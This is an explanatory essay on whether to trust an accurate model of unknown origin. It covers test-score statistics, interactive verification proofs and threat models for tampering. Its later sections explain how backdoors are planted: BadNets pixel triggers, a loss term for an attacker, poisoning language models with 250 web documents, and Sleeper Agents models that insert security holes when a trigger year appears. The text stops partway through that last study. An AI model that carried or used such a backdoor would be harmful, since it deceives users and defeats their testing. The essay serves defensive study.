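# Whether to trust an accurate machine learning model of unknown origin

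## What there is to trust in a model someone else trained

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. A training procedure works out the rule the program follows from data and stores it as a long list of numbers. Banks use such models to sort loan applications, hospitals to read X-rays, and software companies to write code. Many of these organisations never train a model of their own. Training takes technical expertise and heavy computing power, and according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, a shortage of either is reason enough to hand the job to somebody else. The buyer ends up with a model that does well on tests but whose inner workings nobody can read. The maker of the model, or someone who handled it later, may have wanted it to misbehave, which is a less familiar problem than relying on instruments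 and experts we do not understand, as people always have.

### How examples become weights

The simplest loan classifier would multiply the applicant's income by one number and the requested amount by another, add the results, and approve the loan if the total was above zero. Those two multipliers are the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Training usually starts from random weights. It runs a past application through the model, compares the output with the known answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for each application and goes through the whole collection many times. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, stacks many layers of such sums, each feeding the next, and can have billions of weights. A language model is a neural network trained to predict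 the next fragment of a text, and it can write programs if its training texts include enough code.

Anyone can read the lending policy from a model with two weights, but nobody can read it from a model with a billion, because the decision on any one application depends on all of them together. The weights depend on the training examples, the training procedure and the random numbers it started from, so whoever controls one of those ingredients has some control over the model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a hospital that trusts an automated diagnosis must also trust the whole database behind it and the way its makers processed that data.

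A good fit to the training examples is little evidence that a model will do well on new ones. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, points out that a deep network trained on pure noise will fit the noise and then fail on anything new. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training as a test set. In the standard set-up, every example is a pair (x, y), an input and its right answer, drawn at random from a probability distribution P. P is called the input distribution and describes the inputs the model ordinarily meets. A model is a function f from inputs to answers, and its accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for a new draw from P. The developer uses the training set to arrive at f, then estimates its accuracy by its test accuracy, the share of test examples it answers correctly.

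If a developer tries twenty models on the test set and keeps the best one, that model's test score tends to overstate its accuracy. Strictly, a test set is good for only one use. Keeping examples for testing also leaves fewer for training. If the developer keeps the test set out of training and model selection, and the test set is large, test accuracy is a sound estimate of the model's accuracy on further draws from P, within statistical limits.

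### What the user can get hold of

How far a buyer can check a model depends on what the buyer has access to. With query access, the buyer can only send inputs and see outputs, like a customer of an online service. With weight access, the buyer has the full model file, including the weights and the architecture (the plan of layers and connections). Training records are the data, code, settings and internal test results from training the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call these black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access, and use "grey-box" for cases where a user sees only some of the internal values.

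| What the user holds | What the user can do with it | The bank | The coding company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Run test sets; hunt for bad outputs by trial and error | Yes | Yes |
| Weight access | Also calculate which inputs would do most harm, study the model's internal activity, retrain it | If the contract provides it | Yes |
| Training records | Trace a fault to the data or method; aim tests at likely weak points | At most the data it supplied | Seldom |

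Someone with the weights does not have everything that matters, so the table should not be read as a ladder with the weights at the top. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks forms of access by how close they bring an auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch, and even the white-box access it describes usually leaves out the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats access to the model, information about the model and time to examine it as separate quantities. An ordinary customer is unlikely to fare better than the outside evaluators it discusses, who examine the largest developers' models. Two of them, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

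### A bank and a software company

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank sets some applications aside and tests the finished classifier on them. This test is easy to run and makes it hard for Snoogle to lie about accuracy.

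But Snoogle can also build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, and keep a secret key to it. With the key, Snoogle can turn any application into a nearly identical one that the classifier will approve. The change can be as small as the last digits of the requested amount, so that a customer who wants 20,000 asks for, say, 20,013. Those digits are the trigger, the feature of an input that sets off the backdoor, and they differ from one customer to the next. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have turned down. The bank's test applications will almost certainly not contain the right digits, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible amount of querying will find them.

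The software company downloads a language model for free from a public site where many people post files. The model is open-weight, which means its developer has published the weights for anyone to run. The company's engineers choose it because it scores high on published coding tests. They install it on the company's own machines, so that no source code leaves the building, and use it to write and edit programs. The company has all the model's weights, but it does not know what code was in the training data, who wrote that code, or what happened to the file before it reached the download page.

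The inputs also differ. A loan application has five fields, while the coding model takes in engineers' requests, the company's own files, customers' bug reports and the documentation of other people's software. Its output is code that will run, and one weak password check in a program that otherwise works perfectly can cause damage years later.

### Accurate, and still a failure

Any fault in either model is most likely an accident. The model may have learned a shortcut, which is an accidental pattern it uses in place of the feature that matters. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, taking the healthy images from one public collection and the infected ones from another. The model does very well in tests, but part of what it has learned is to tell the two collections apart, for instance by the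 amount of empty space above the patient's shoulders. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some X-ray images, which describes the machine and not the patient's lungs. A loan classifier could go wrong in the same way if most of the bad loans in its training data came through one branch and the model learned to recognise that branch's paperwork.

A model that relies on a shortcut fails when circumstances change. Because nobody has deliberately hidden the shortcut, a tester who brings in data from another hospital or another branch has a fair chance of exposing it. Tampering is harder to expose, because the tamperer knows roughly what tests to expect and can make the model pass them. The model then fails on inputs the tamperer picked, at a time that suits them.

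The model may also not be the one it is said to be. The file on the download page could be an altered copy under a respected name, and a company that rents a model online must rely on the seller to say which model it is using. The published score may then be honestly reported but describe a different model, in which case more testing of that model would not help the user.

### Trustworthy for a use

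Accuracy measures a model's average performance on the inputs that ordinarily turn up. The bank needs a model that is trustworthy for its use, meaning there is good reason to expect acceptable behaviour on every input that matters in that use, including inputs an adversary chooses. Acceptable behaviour need not always be correct. A bank that has priced in the losses can tolerate a classifier that misjudges one applicant in twenty, but not one that lets applicants choose the verdict.

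A line of arithmetic shows how far apart the two standards can lie. Let f be an honest classifier and g a backdoored copy, and let B be the set of inputs on which they disagree. Outside B their answers are identical, so

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(B),

where P(B) is the chance that an ordinary input falls in B. If that happens to one ordinary application in a billion, the two accuracies differ by at most one part in a billion. A customer with Snoogle's key, meanwhile, lands in B every time.

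The words "for a use" matter even when everyone is honest. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that predicted the risk from pneumonia and rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. The rating was statistically right, because asthmatics with pneumonia did well when hospitals treated them more aggressively. The prediction would be useful for forecasting outcomes under existing care, but it could kill patients if a hospital used it to decide who needs aggressive treatment.

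Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give a test for whether a user's trust in a model has the right basis. They treat all trust in a model as trust that it will keep a particular contract, and they ask that people state the contract. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to imagine making the model worse at keeping the contract. If the user's trust would fall as a result, it is warranted. Trust based on an attractive interface is unwarranted, because the interface would look just as good if the model were broken.

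The test gives different results for two contracts the bank might rely on. The bank's trust in the contract "this classifier judges ordinary applications well" is warranted, because if Snoogle had delivered a poor classifier, the score would have dropped and the bank would have been less confident. Its trust in the contract "no applicant can buy an approval" is unwarranted, because replacing the honest classifier with the backdoored one changes neither the score nor the bank's confidence. This would be true even if Snoogle were entirely honest. Jacovi and Miller allow that unwarranted trust may never be betrayed, in which case the bank would just have been lucky.

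### The case for a good record

Some people think a good record is enough reason to trust a model. The best-known defence of this view comes from medicine. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct an argument that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. Critics object that machine learning models find only associations, have no theory behind them and don't explain their outputs. London replies that much of medicine has the same limitations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for generations before anyone knew how it worked. Medicine deals with this by testing treatments in randomised trials. On this view, hospitals should test black-box models the same way and use them only for tasks on which trials have shown that they work.

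Ratti and Zuchowski report one such trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women in a breast-screening programme to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Cancer detection rates were similar in the two groups, and the readers in the AI group had much less work. This is strong evidence, far better than a score on stored images, because it comes from the real setting. But Ratti and Zuchowski caution that trials aren't guaranteed to work for drugs just because drugs are opaque, and that we know they work from decades of practice. Researchers would have to establish the same confidence in machine learning with methods specific to it.

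*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that a researcher may justifiably believe the output of a reliable computer simulation without having followed its steps, which are too many for any person to check. This view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Evidence that a simulation is reliable can come from four sources: checks of the program against its mathematics and against the world, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

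On this view, a high score is not enough to justify trust. Durán illustrates this in later work with a notorious example, a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. To check that the result was not an artefact of overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to 48 per cent. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify anyone in believing that a given person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any body of knowledge about them. For Durán, technical performance, a sound link to existing knowledge and scrutiny by the relevant community are all necessary.

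Reliabilism gives less support for trusting a model of unknown origin than its critics tend to assume. Durán calls an algorithm reliable when competent people have specified, coded, used and maintained it by good methods. Much of the evidence for that is in the training records, which the buyer does not have. Durán and Formanek also require the sources of reliability to be reliable themselves. They give the example of a simulation that nobody should trust because its random-number generator does not produce random numbers. In the bank's case, the sources of reliability include Snoogle, so Snoogle would have to be reliable too.

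### The case against

Rudin argues against any use of black boxes in high-stakes decisions because they are usually unnecessary. When the data are a table of meaningful quantities, simple models tend to do about as well as complicated ones. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also objects that companies profit from selling secret models but seldom suffer when those models are wrong. One of her proposals is to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well.

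This is very good advice for the bank. Loan applications are the sort of data Rudin has in mind, and Snoogle could not hide a rule about the last digits of the amount in a five-line scoring table. The advice does not help the software company, because nobody has a readable list of rules that can write programs.

Vandenburgh objects that even a reliable model may be right for the wrong reason. Someone who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14 has a true and reasonable belief but does not know the time. A user of the Covid model that measures the space above people's shoulders has a similar problem. Vandenburgh argues that to trust a model's outputs, a user must be in a position to know that they are correct, and that knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been wrong. This standard suits the bank's problem well because an adversary changes which errors could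 easily happen. The fatal digits would practically never appear in an application by chance, but an applicant can easily get them once Snoogle is selling them.

Grote and colleagues raise a more practical doubt. A history of successful use and the approval of experts are good evidence when a field has settled standards for using such tools. In medicine and criminal justice, machine learning is unsettling those standards, and people disagree about how much weight a judge should give to a risk score. Computational reliabilism may therefore depend on the grounds for trust that it was meant to provide.

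### Where the argument from reliability breaks

Durán and Formanek quote Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good espresso today and is still available tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. They generalise that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal.

The argument for trusting a model requires three things besides a good record. The model must still be the same one, which is the point of the machine "remaining at one's disposal". Future inputs must resemble past ones. And nobody may be choosing inputs to make the model err at the user's expense. This last condition can be assumed for an espresso machine, because nobody gains from a bad cup, and it could be assumed in the breast-screening trial, because nobody was making mammograms to fool the reader.

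Next month's applicants at the bank will be much like last month's, and if a recession changes them, the bank can notice and test the model again. But the bank can't assume that applications are written without regard to the model's answer. Applicants all want to be approved, and some can buy from Snoogle the digits that produce an approval. A check for unusual inputs will pass their applications, because a request for 20,013 looks as ordinary as any other. Ten thousand sound decisions therefore support a prediction only about applicants who don't have those digits. Waiting doesn't help, because the record will show no problem until Snoogle makes its first sale.

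For the software company, the first problem is that published coding tests don't closely resemble its own work, even if nobody has been dishonest. The tests tend to be short and self-contained, while the company's programs are large, old and full of libraries that no outsider has seen. IBM's Watson for Oncology had a similar problem. It had been a success in the United States, but Durán notes that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The company can fix much of this by testing the model on its own past work, which also checks the file it actually has, even if the download page mislabels it.

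The assumption that nobody is choosing the inputs is harder to restore. Strangers write some of the coding model's input, and one who knows the trigger can put it in a bug report. If the trigger is a future date, nobody has to send anything, because the attacker chose the date before the company downloaded the file.

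## What a test score proves and what it leaves open

Testing is the easiest check the bank and the software company can run, and it requires only query access. It also provides a mathematical guarantee for any model, readable or not, but the guarantee has conditions that an attacker can get around without changing the score.

### What ten thousand examples prove

Suppose the bank draws n past applications at random from the input distribution P, and the classifier gets a share q of them wrong. Let p be its true error rate, the chance of a wrong answer on a new draw from P. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that q and p differ by more than a margin t:

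Pr(|q − p| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side of the inequality falls to 5 per cent at t ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the classifier gets 5 per cent of 10,000 test applications wrong, the bank can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the classifier's true error rate is between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. This range is wide because the inequality allows for the worst case, a classifier that is wrong half the time. At an error rate near 5 per cent, the usual calculation for proportions gives a margin of only about 0.4 percentage points.

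The formula doesn't include any property of the model, so it applies whether the model has two weights or a billion. It doesn't include the number of possible applications either. It holds as long as the bank draws its test applications independently from P and knows the right answer to each, and nobody adjusts the model after seeing them. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so cutting Hoeffding's margin from 1.4 points to 0.1 takes about 1.8 million examples.

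Some failures are so bad that a user wants to see none. The software company might give its model 10,000 programming tasks and check that it never deletes files outside the project folder. If the chance of a deletion is p per task, the chance of n clean tasks is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n tasks without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". For 10,000 clean tasks, the limit is 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a company that runs a thousand tasks a day could still lose files every three or four days.

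### Inputs that somebody chooses

In both calculations, p is a probability over inputs drawn from the distribution P, so neither calculation limits how the model behaves on other inputs, such as the applications that Snoogle's customers have altered.

Suppose a trigger turns up in one ordinary application in a billion. The chance that at least one of 10,000 test applications contains it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

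or about 1 in 100,000. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting it even once, the bank would need three billion applications. An attacker who knows the trigger can present it every time.

Even if a test application happened to trigger a backdoor, the bank probably wouldn't notice. A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate gets about 500 of the 10,000 test applications wrong, and an approval caused by the backdoor would look like any other mistake.

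If one applicant in a thousand buys the trigger from Snoogle, the rate of triggered approvals rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because the applications no longer come from P. The bank is unlikely to notice the increase in a routine accuracy check, since a change of 0.1 percentage points is well within the margin of error of a 10,000-example test.

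### Failures too rare to measure

Engineers found that testing has limits even when nobody has tampered with the software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with ten thousand copies running at once.

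Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. From this trend, they projected that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

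*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion about ultra-high dependability in 1993. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, although the standard's guidance recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood argues that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a tester has no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), barely more than a half.

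These results still apply to a loan classifier that can answer thousands of queries a second, because a bank can't check enough of the answers. Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system with the same reliability target received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days. However, they also point out that testers must work out whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. A bank could run three billion queries, but it learns the right answer for a loan only when the borrower repays or defaults, perhaps years later, and no bank has three billion finished loans.

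### How an honest score misleads

A score can also mislead when nobody is attacking the model. One cause is leaked test items, which are questions that the model was trained on or that its developer saw before the test. The developer of a language model may not know of the leak, because published tests get copied around the web, which supplies much of the training text. If a share c of the items has leaked and the model reproduces those answers, a model with true accuracy a will score c + (1 − c)a. With a fifth of the items leaked, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 76 per cent. Hoeffding's margin doesn't cover this error, and a bigger test with the same proportion of leaks won't reduce it.

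*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) notes that a model's owner can overfit to a test set just by knowing its contents, even if the set is a fair sample. The best protection is to test on examples that didn't exist when the developer finished the model. The software company can use programming tasks that its engineers completed after the file appeared on the download page.

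Another cause is a change in the population, for which Couteau and colleagues also give a bound. The total variation distance τ between two populations is the most that the probability of any one event differs between them. The model's accuracy on one population is within τ of its accuracy on the other. The bound is much weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a share β of the tested population, accuracy can differ by up to 2τ/(β − τ). If τ is one percentage point, overall accuracy can change by at most one point, but the bound for a group making up a tenth of applicants is 22 points. The test score doesn't provide τ, so the bank has to get it from another source.

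A medical case shows how large the drop can be. Hundreds of American hospitals used a proprietary model sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on the measure of separation where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the model scored 0.63 in Michigan. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all patients.

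This can happen without any dishonesty, because hospitals differ in their patients, their record-keeping and what they count as sepsis. The Michigan team could check the model using only its outputs and their own records of who had fallen ill, without understanding how it worked. Any user with query access and good records can do the same.

Shortcuts are hard to notice from a test score because the test set usually contains the same accidental pattern as the training set. Suppose the branch that handled an application correctly predicts the outcome in 95 per cent of the bank's records. A classifier that looks only at the branch will score 95 per cent, which is a sound estimate of its accuracy on further records of the same kind. But in about 500 of the ten thousand test applications, the branch predicts the wrong outcome, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. An analyst who sorts these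 mistakes by branch will see the pattern. A trigger that appears in only one in a billion applications would almost certainly cause no mistakes in the test set. A shortcut can still serve as an accidental trigger, since an applicant who found out about this one could get a different decision by applying through the other branch.

### Right once and right every time

Language models may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, because they usually choose their words partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently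 across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent.

These figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, errors that matter little to a company that wants code. To guard against leaks, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google invites the public to send in more questions that current models get wrong, to keep the test up to date.

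The software company will get more use from the method than from the figures. Its engineers can run each test task several times, reword it slightly, and count it as passed only if the model succeeds every time. This check matters most when the model works through many steps without supervision. If each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a job with twenty steps succeeds only 54 per cent of the time.

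### Checking a seller's claim at low cost

So far the user has done all the testing, which requires labelled examples (inputs with known right answers). These can be expensive. The model's owner usually has far more of them than the user, but also has a reason to lie. Computer scientists have asked whether a user can let the owner do most of the testing and still catch a false claim.

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at MIT, imagines a seller who wants a million dollars for a model with 80 per cent accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can check the 80 per cent with an ordinary test. Finding out whether 80 per cent is good is harder, because that depends on how predictable the outcomes are and on what other models could have achieved.

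Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this into a precise problem, PAC verification. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Buyer and seller agree on a class H of candidate models, and the buyer wants a model h with

error(h) ≤ (lowest error in H) + ε.

Finding such a model from scratch takes on the order of d/ε² labelled examples. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the class H is. It is the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. In PAC verification, the buyer and seller exchange messages, and the buyer then accepts a model or walks away. The buyer very probably gets a good model if the seller follows the protocol, and very probably doesn't accept a bad one even if the seller cheats with unlimited computing power.

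In the simplest example, each rule in the class approves every applicant whose income is above some cut-off. Suppose the seller's rule has an error rate of 15 per cent, and the seller says no cut-off could do better. To prove it, the seller points to two groups, each making up 15 per cent of all applicants: people who earned less than 30,000 and repaid, and people who earned more than 50,000 and defaulted. A cut-off low enough to approve anyone in the first group also approves everyone in the second, and any higher cut-off rejects everyone in the first. Every cut-off therefore misjudges at least one whole group, so its error rate is at least 15 per cent. The buyer only has to check the sizes of the two groups, which takes a fixed number of random examples for a given precision.

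Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extend this to rules made of d cut-offs placed end to end. The buyer then needs roughly √d labelled examples, while learning the rule takes about d. For d = 10,000, that means about 100 examples instead of about 10,000, leaving aside constants and logarithms. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it only ensures that the error is at most about twice the lowest possible. The buyer needs fewer examples because the method uses identity testing, which checks whether data fit a claimed distribution without learning the distribution from scratch. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification and a form of identity testing are closely related.

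The seller can help only to a limited extent. Shafer presents a theorem that, for any class, a buyer who must allow for every possible distribution needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random examples. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues constructed a class for which verifying a model takes about as many examples as learning one.

The buyer can save much more if unlabelled inputs are cheap, every input has one definite right answer, and the seller can look that answer up. The buyer sends the seller a long list of inputs, a few of which it has already labelled, and the seller labels them all without knowing which ones the buyer will check. If the seller's labels match the buyer's on those hidden examples, the buyer trains a model on the whole list. With 300 hidden examples, a seller who falsifies more than 1 per cent of the labels escapes detection less than 5 per cent of the time, by the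 rule of three. The check may still miss a smaller share of false labels, and a few well-chosen ones can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, reduced the buyer's share further for some classes. For rules that depend on only k of n yes-or-no fields, the buyer needs on the order of 2^k random examples, however large n is. This result assumes that every combination of field values is equally common, which is not true of loan applications. They also show that if the honest seller is allowed unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no functions, and they consider that case trivial.

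### Proving a score for a model nobody can read

PAC verification compares a model with a known class of alternatives. *Refereed Learning* (2025) observes that such work mostly concerns how a particular learning algorithm is executed, and that judging an opaque model whose training is unknown is a different task. Couteau and colleagues address that task with an interactive proof of proximity, a protocol in which the user checks that a claimed figure is close to the true one. The protocol needs only query access to a finished model.

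Suppose a developer claims that its coding model fails on 5 per cent of tasks, and the software company wants to reject the claim if it is wrong by more than two percentage points. In the simplest version, the company draws about 74,000 fresh tasks and sends them to the developer, which runs the model on all of them, judges every result and returns the verdicts. The company rejects the claim if the failure rate in those verdicts is more than one percentage point away from 5 per cent. Otherwise, it picks about 600 of the tasks at random, runs the model on them and judges the results itself, and rejects the claim if any of the developer's verdicts on them is wrong.

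A developer whose claim is two points out would almost certainly have to falsify at least 0.5 per cent of the verdicts to pass the first check, and 600 random checks would catch that 95 times in 100. Allowing for an unlucky sample as well, such a claim survives at most one time in ten. Without the developer's help, the company would have to judge about 18,000 results to tell a true claim from one that is two points out. In general, if g is the gap between the error rates the company will accept and those it must reject, the number of results the company must judge grows with 1/g, and the number the developer must judge grows with 1/g².

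| Method | What the user does | What the owner does | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Labels about 1/g² examples | Nothing | The error rate on P, to within g |
| Certificate for d cut-offs | Labels about √d examples | Finds the rule and the certificate | The error is at most about twice the best in the class |
| Hidden labels | Labels about 1/ε examples | Labels about d/ε² inputs | The error is within about ε of the best in the class |
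| Spot-checked score | Collects about 1/g² inputs, judges about 1/g | Judges about 1/g² | The claimed rate is right on P, to within g |

Collecting the inputs remains a burden. Couteau and colleagues prove that help from the owner cannot reduce the 1/g² fresh inputs, except when the rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. The software company would also have to send its tasks to the developer, though it chose a downloadable model to keep its source code in the building.

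A public program that generates test tasks from random numbers avoids both problems. The developer and the company agree on the program, and a later lottery draw supplies the random numbers, so the developer can't prepare for particular tasks. The developer evaluates its model once, and any number of users can then check the result with about 1/g evaluations each. This would suit an open-weight model with thousands of users. The proof covers only generated tasks, and a user who wants to apply it to real work must show separately that the generated tasks resemble that work.

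The two sides must also judge results in nearly the same way. Couteau and colleagues have a version that tolerates disagreement averaging less than half of g. With a two-point gap, the developer's and the company's reviewers would have to differ on fewer than one result in a hundred, which is a lot to ask of people reviewing code. The model must also stay the same throughout. The guarantee would not cover a developer who could swap the model after seeing the test tasks.

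These proofs also differ from proofs about training. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out that a seller can carry out a training procedure as promised and still deliver a poor model, for instance because the data were bad. A proof about accuracy applies to the finished model, however the seller produced it.

For the bank, though, the result is still an average. Couteau and colleagues show how to certify a form of robustness by generating pairs of inputs, an original and a slightly altered copy, and counting how often the model's answer changes. They say that this covers the alterations the generator tends to produce, not every permitted one. Snoogle could follow the protocol honestly and certify only true figures, and its classifier would still pass, because random alterations practically never contain a working trigger.

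## How a model can be tampered with and keep its score

Snoogle's classifier passes the bank's tests because Snoogle chose the trigger and the bank cannot guess it. Many people handle a model before it is used, so others could also plant a trigger that the user cannot guess. To decide which of them to worry about, the user needs a threat model, which is a statement of who might tamper, at which stage, with what knowledge and for what purpose. Without one, the user may choose the wrong check. For instance, confirming that a file arrived unaltered will not detect a backdoor that the trainer built in.

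| Stage | Who could tamper | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone whose web pages or code the developer collects | No access to the model |
| Training by a hired firm | The firm or one of its employees | Control of the data, training code and weights, which the firm has anyway |
| Fine-tuning (a short further round of training that adapts a finished model) | Anyone who adapts a published model and passes it on | A copy of the weights, some examples and a rented processor |
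| Direct edits to the weights | An insider or intruder | Permission to write to the stored file |
| Repackaging | Anyone who converts, compresses or re-uploads a model | A copy of the files and an account on a download site |

An attacker could also tamper with a model through the software tools that developers use to build it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These tools contain millions of lines of code from thousands of contributors, any of whom could slip in a flaw.

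### The hired trainer

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the best-known early demonstration of such tampering in *BadNets* (2017). They imagined a user who outsources the training of a neural network and accepts the result only if it is accurate enough on test data the trainer has never seen. Acting as a dishonest trainer, they added a few bright pixels to the corner of some training images in a standard collection of handwritten digits and gave those images false labels. The network read ordinary digits about as accurately as an honestly trained one, but it gave the false answer almost every time the pixels were present.

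They repeated the experiment with American road signs. When a stop sign had a yellow square the size of a sticky note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign about 90 per cent of the time. On ordinary signs, its accuracy stayed close to that of a network that had not been tampered with.

The score survives because the attacker's goal hardly competes with the user's. An honest trainer minimises L_clean, the error on ordinary examples. A dishonest one minimises

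L = L_clean + λ·L_attack,

where L_attack measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen answer on inputs with the trigger, and λ sets how much that matters. If the trigger practically never occurs in ordinary examples, a network that can recognise it can make both terms small at once. Large networks have room to spare for this. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found a few units that responded only to the trigger.

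A careless attacker can still change a model's scores. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares backdoored language models with copies that had a clean round of fine-tuning. Accuracy hardly changed on three common benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the change ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. A user would need the clean copy to notice this, and few people would suspect tampering if the score had risen by ten points.

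### Text on the public web

Someone with no access to a model or its developer can still tamper with it through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to plant a behaviour. Language models are exposed because they learn from the web, where anyone can publish. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of an American intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it relies on.

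In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to tamper with language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the trained models produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers tested 100, 250 and 500 documents, and 100 did not work reliably. Each model had an amount of training text suited to its size, so the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to supply a fixed share of the training data, which would have made large models fairly safe because even a tiny share of a huge collection is a lot of text.

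A likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears only in the 250 poisoned documents, so training on the billions of other words doesn't weaken what the model learns about it. The model also stays accurate because those documents don't change how it handles ordinary inputs.

Gibberish is easy to teach, however, and does little for an attacker who wants to break into a company. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* quotes Anthropic's caution that the result may not hold for harder behaviours, such as backdooring code, or for models much larger than those in the study. The developer may also filter out documents that an attacker plants on the web, and the attacker can't find out whether the poisoning worked until the model is released.

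### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After training a language model on web text, developers train it further, partly to make it safe. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether this further training would remove an existing backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024, then put the models through standard safety training.

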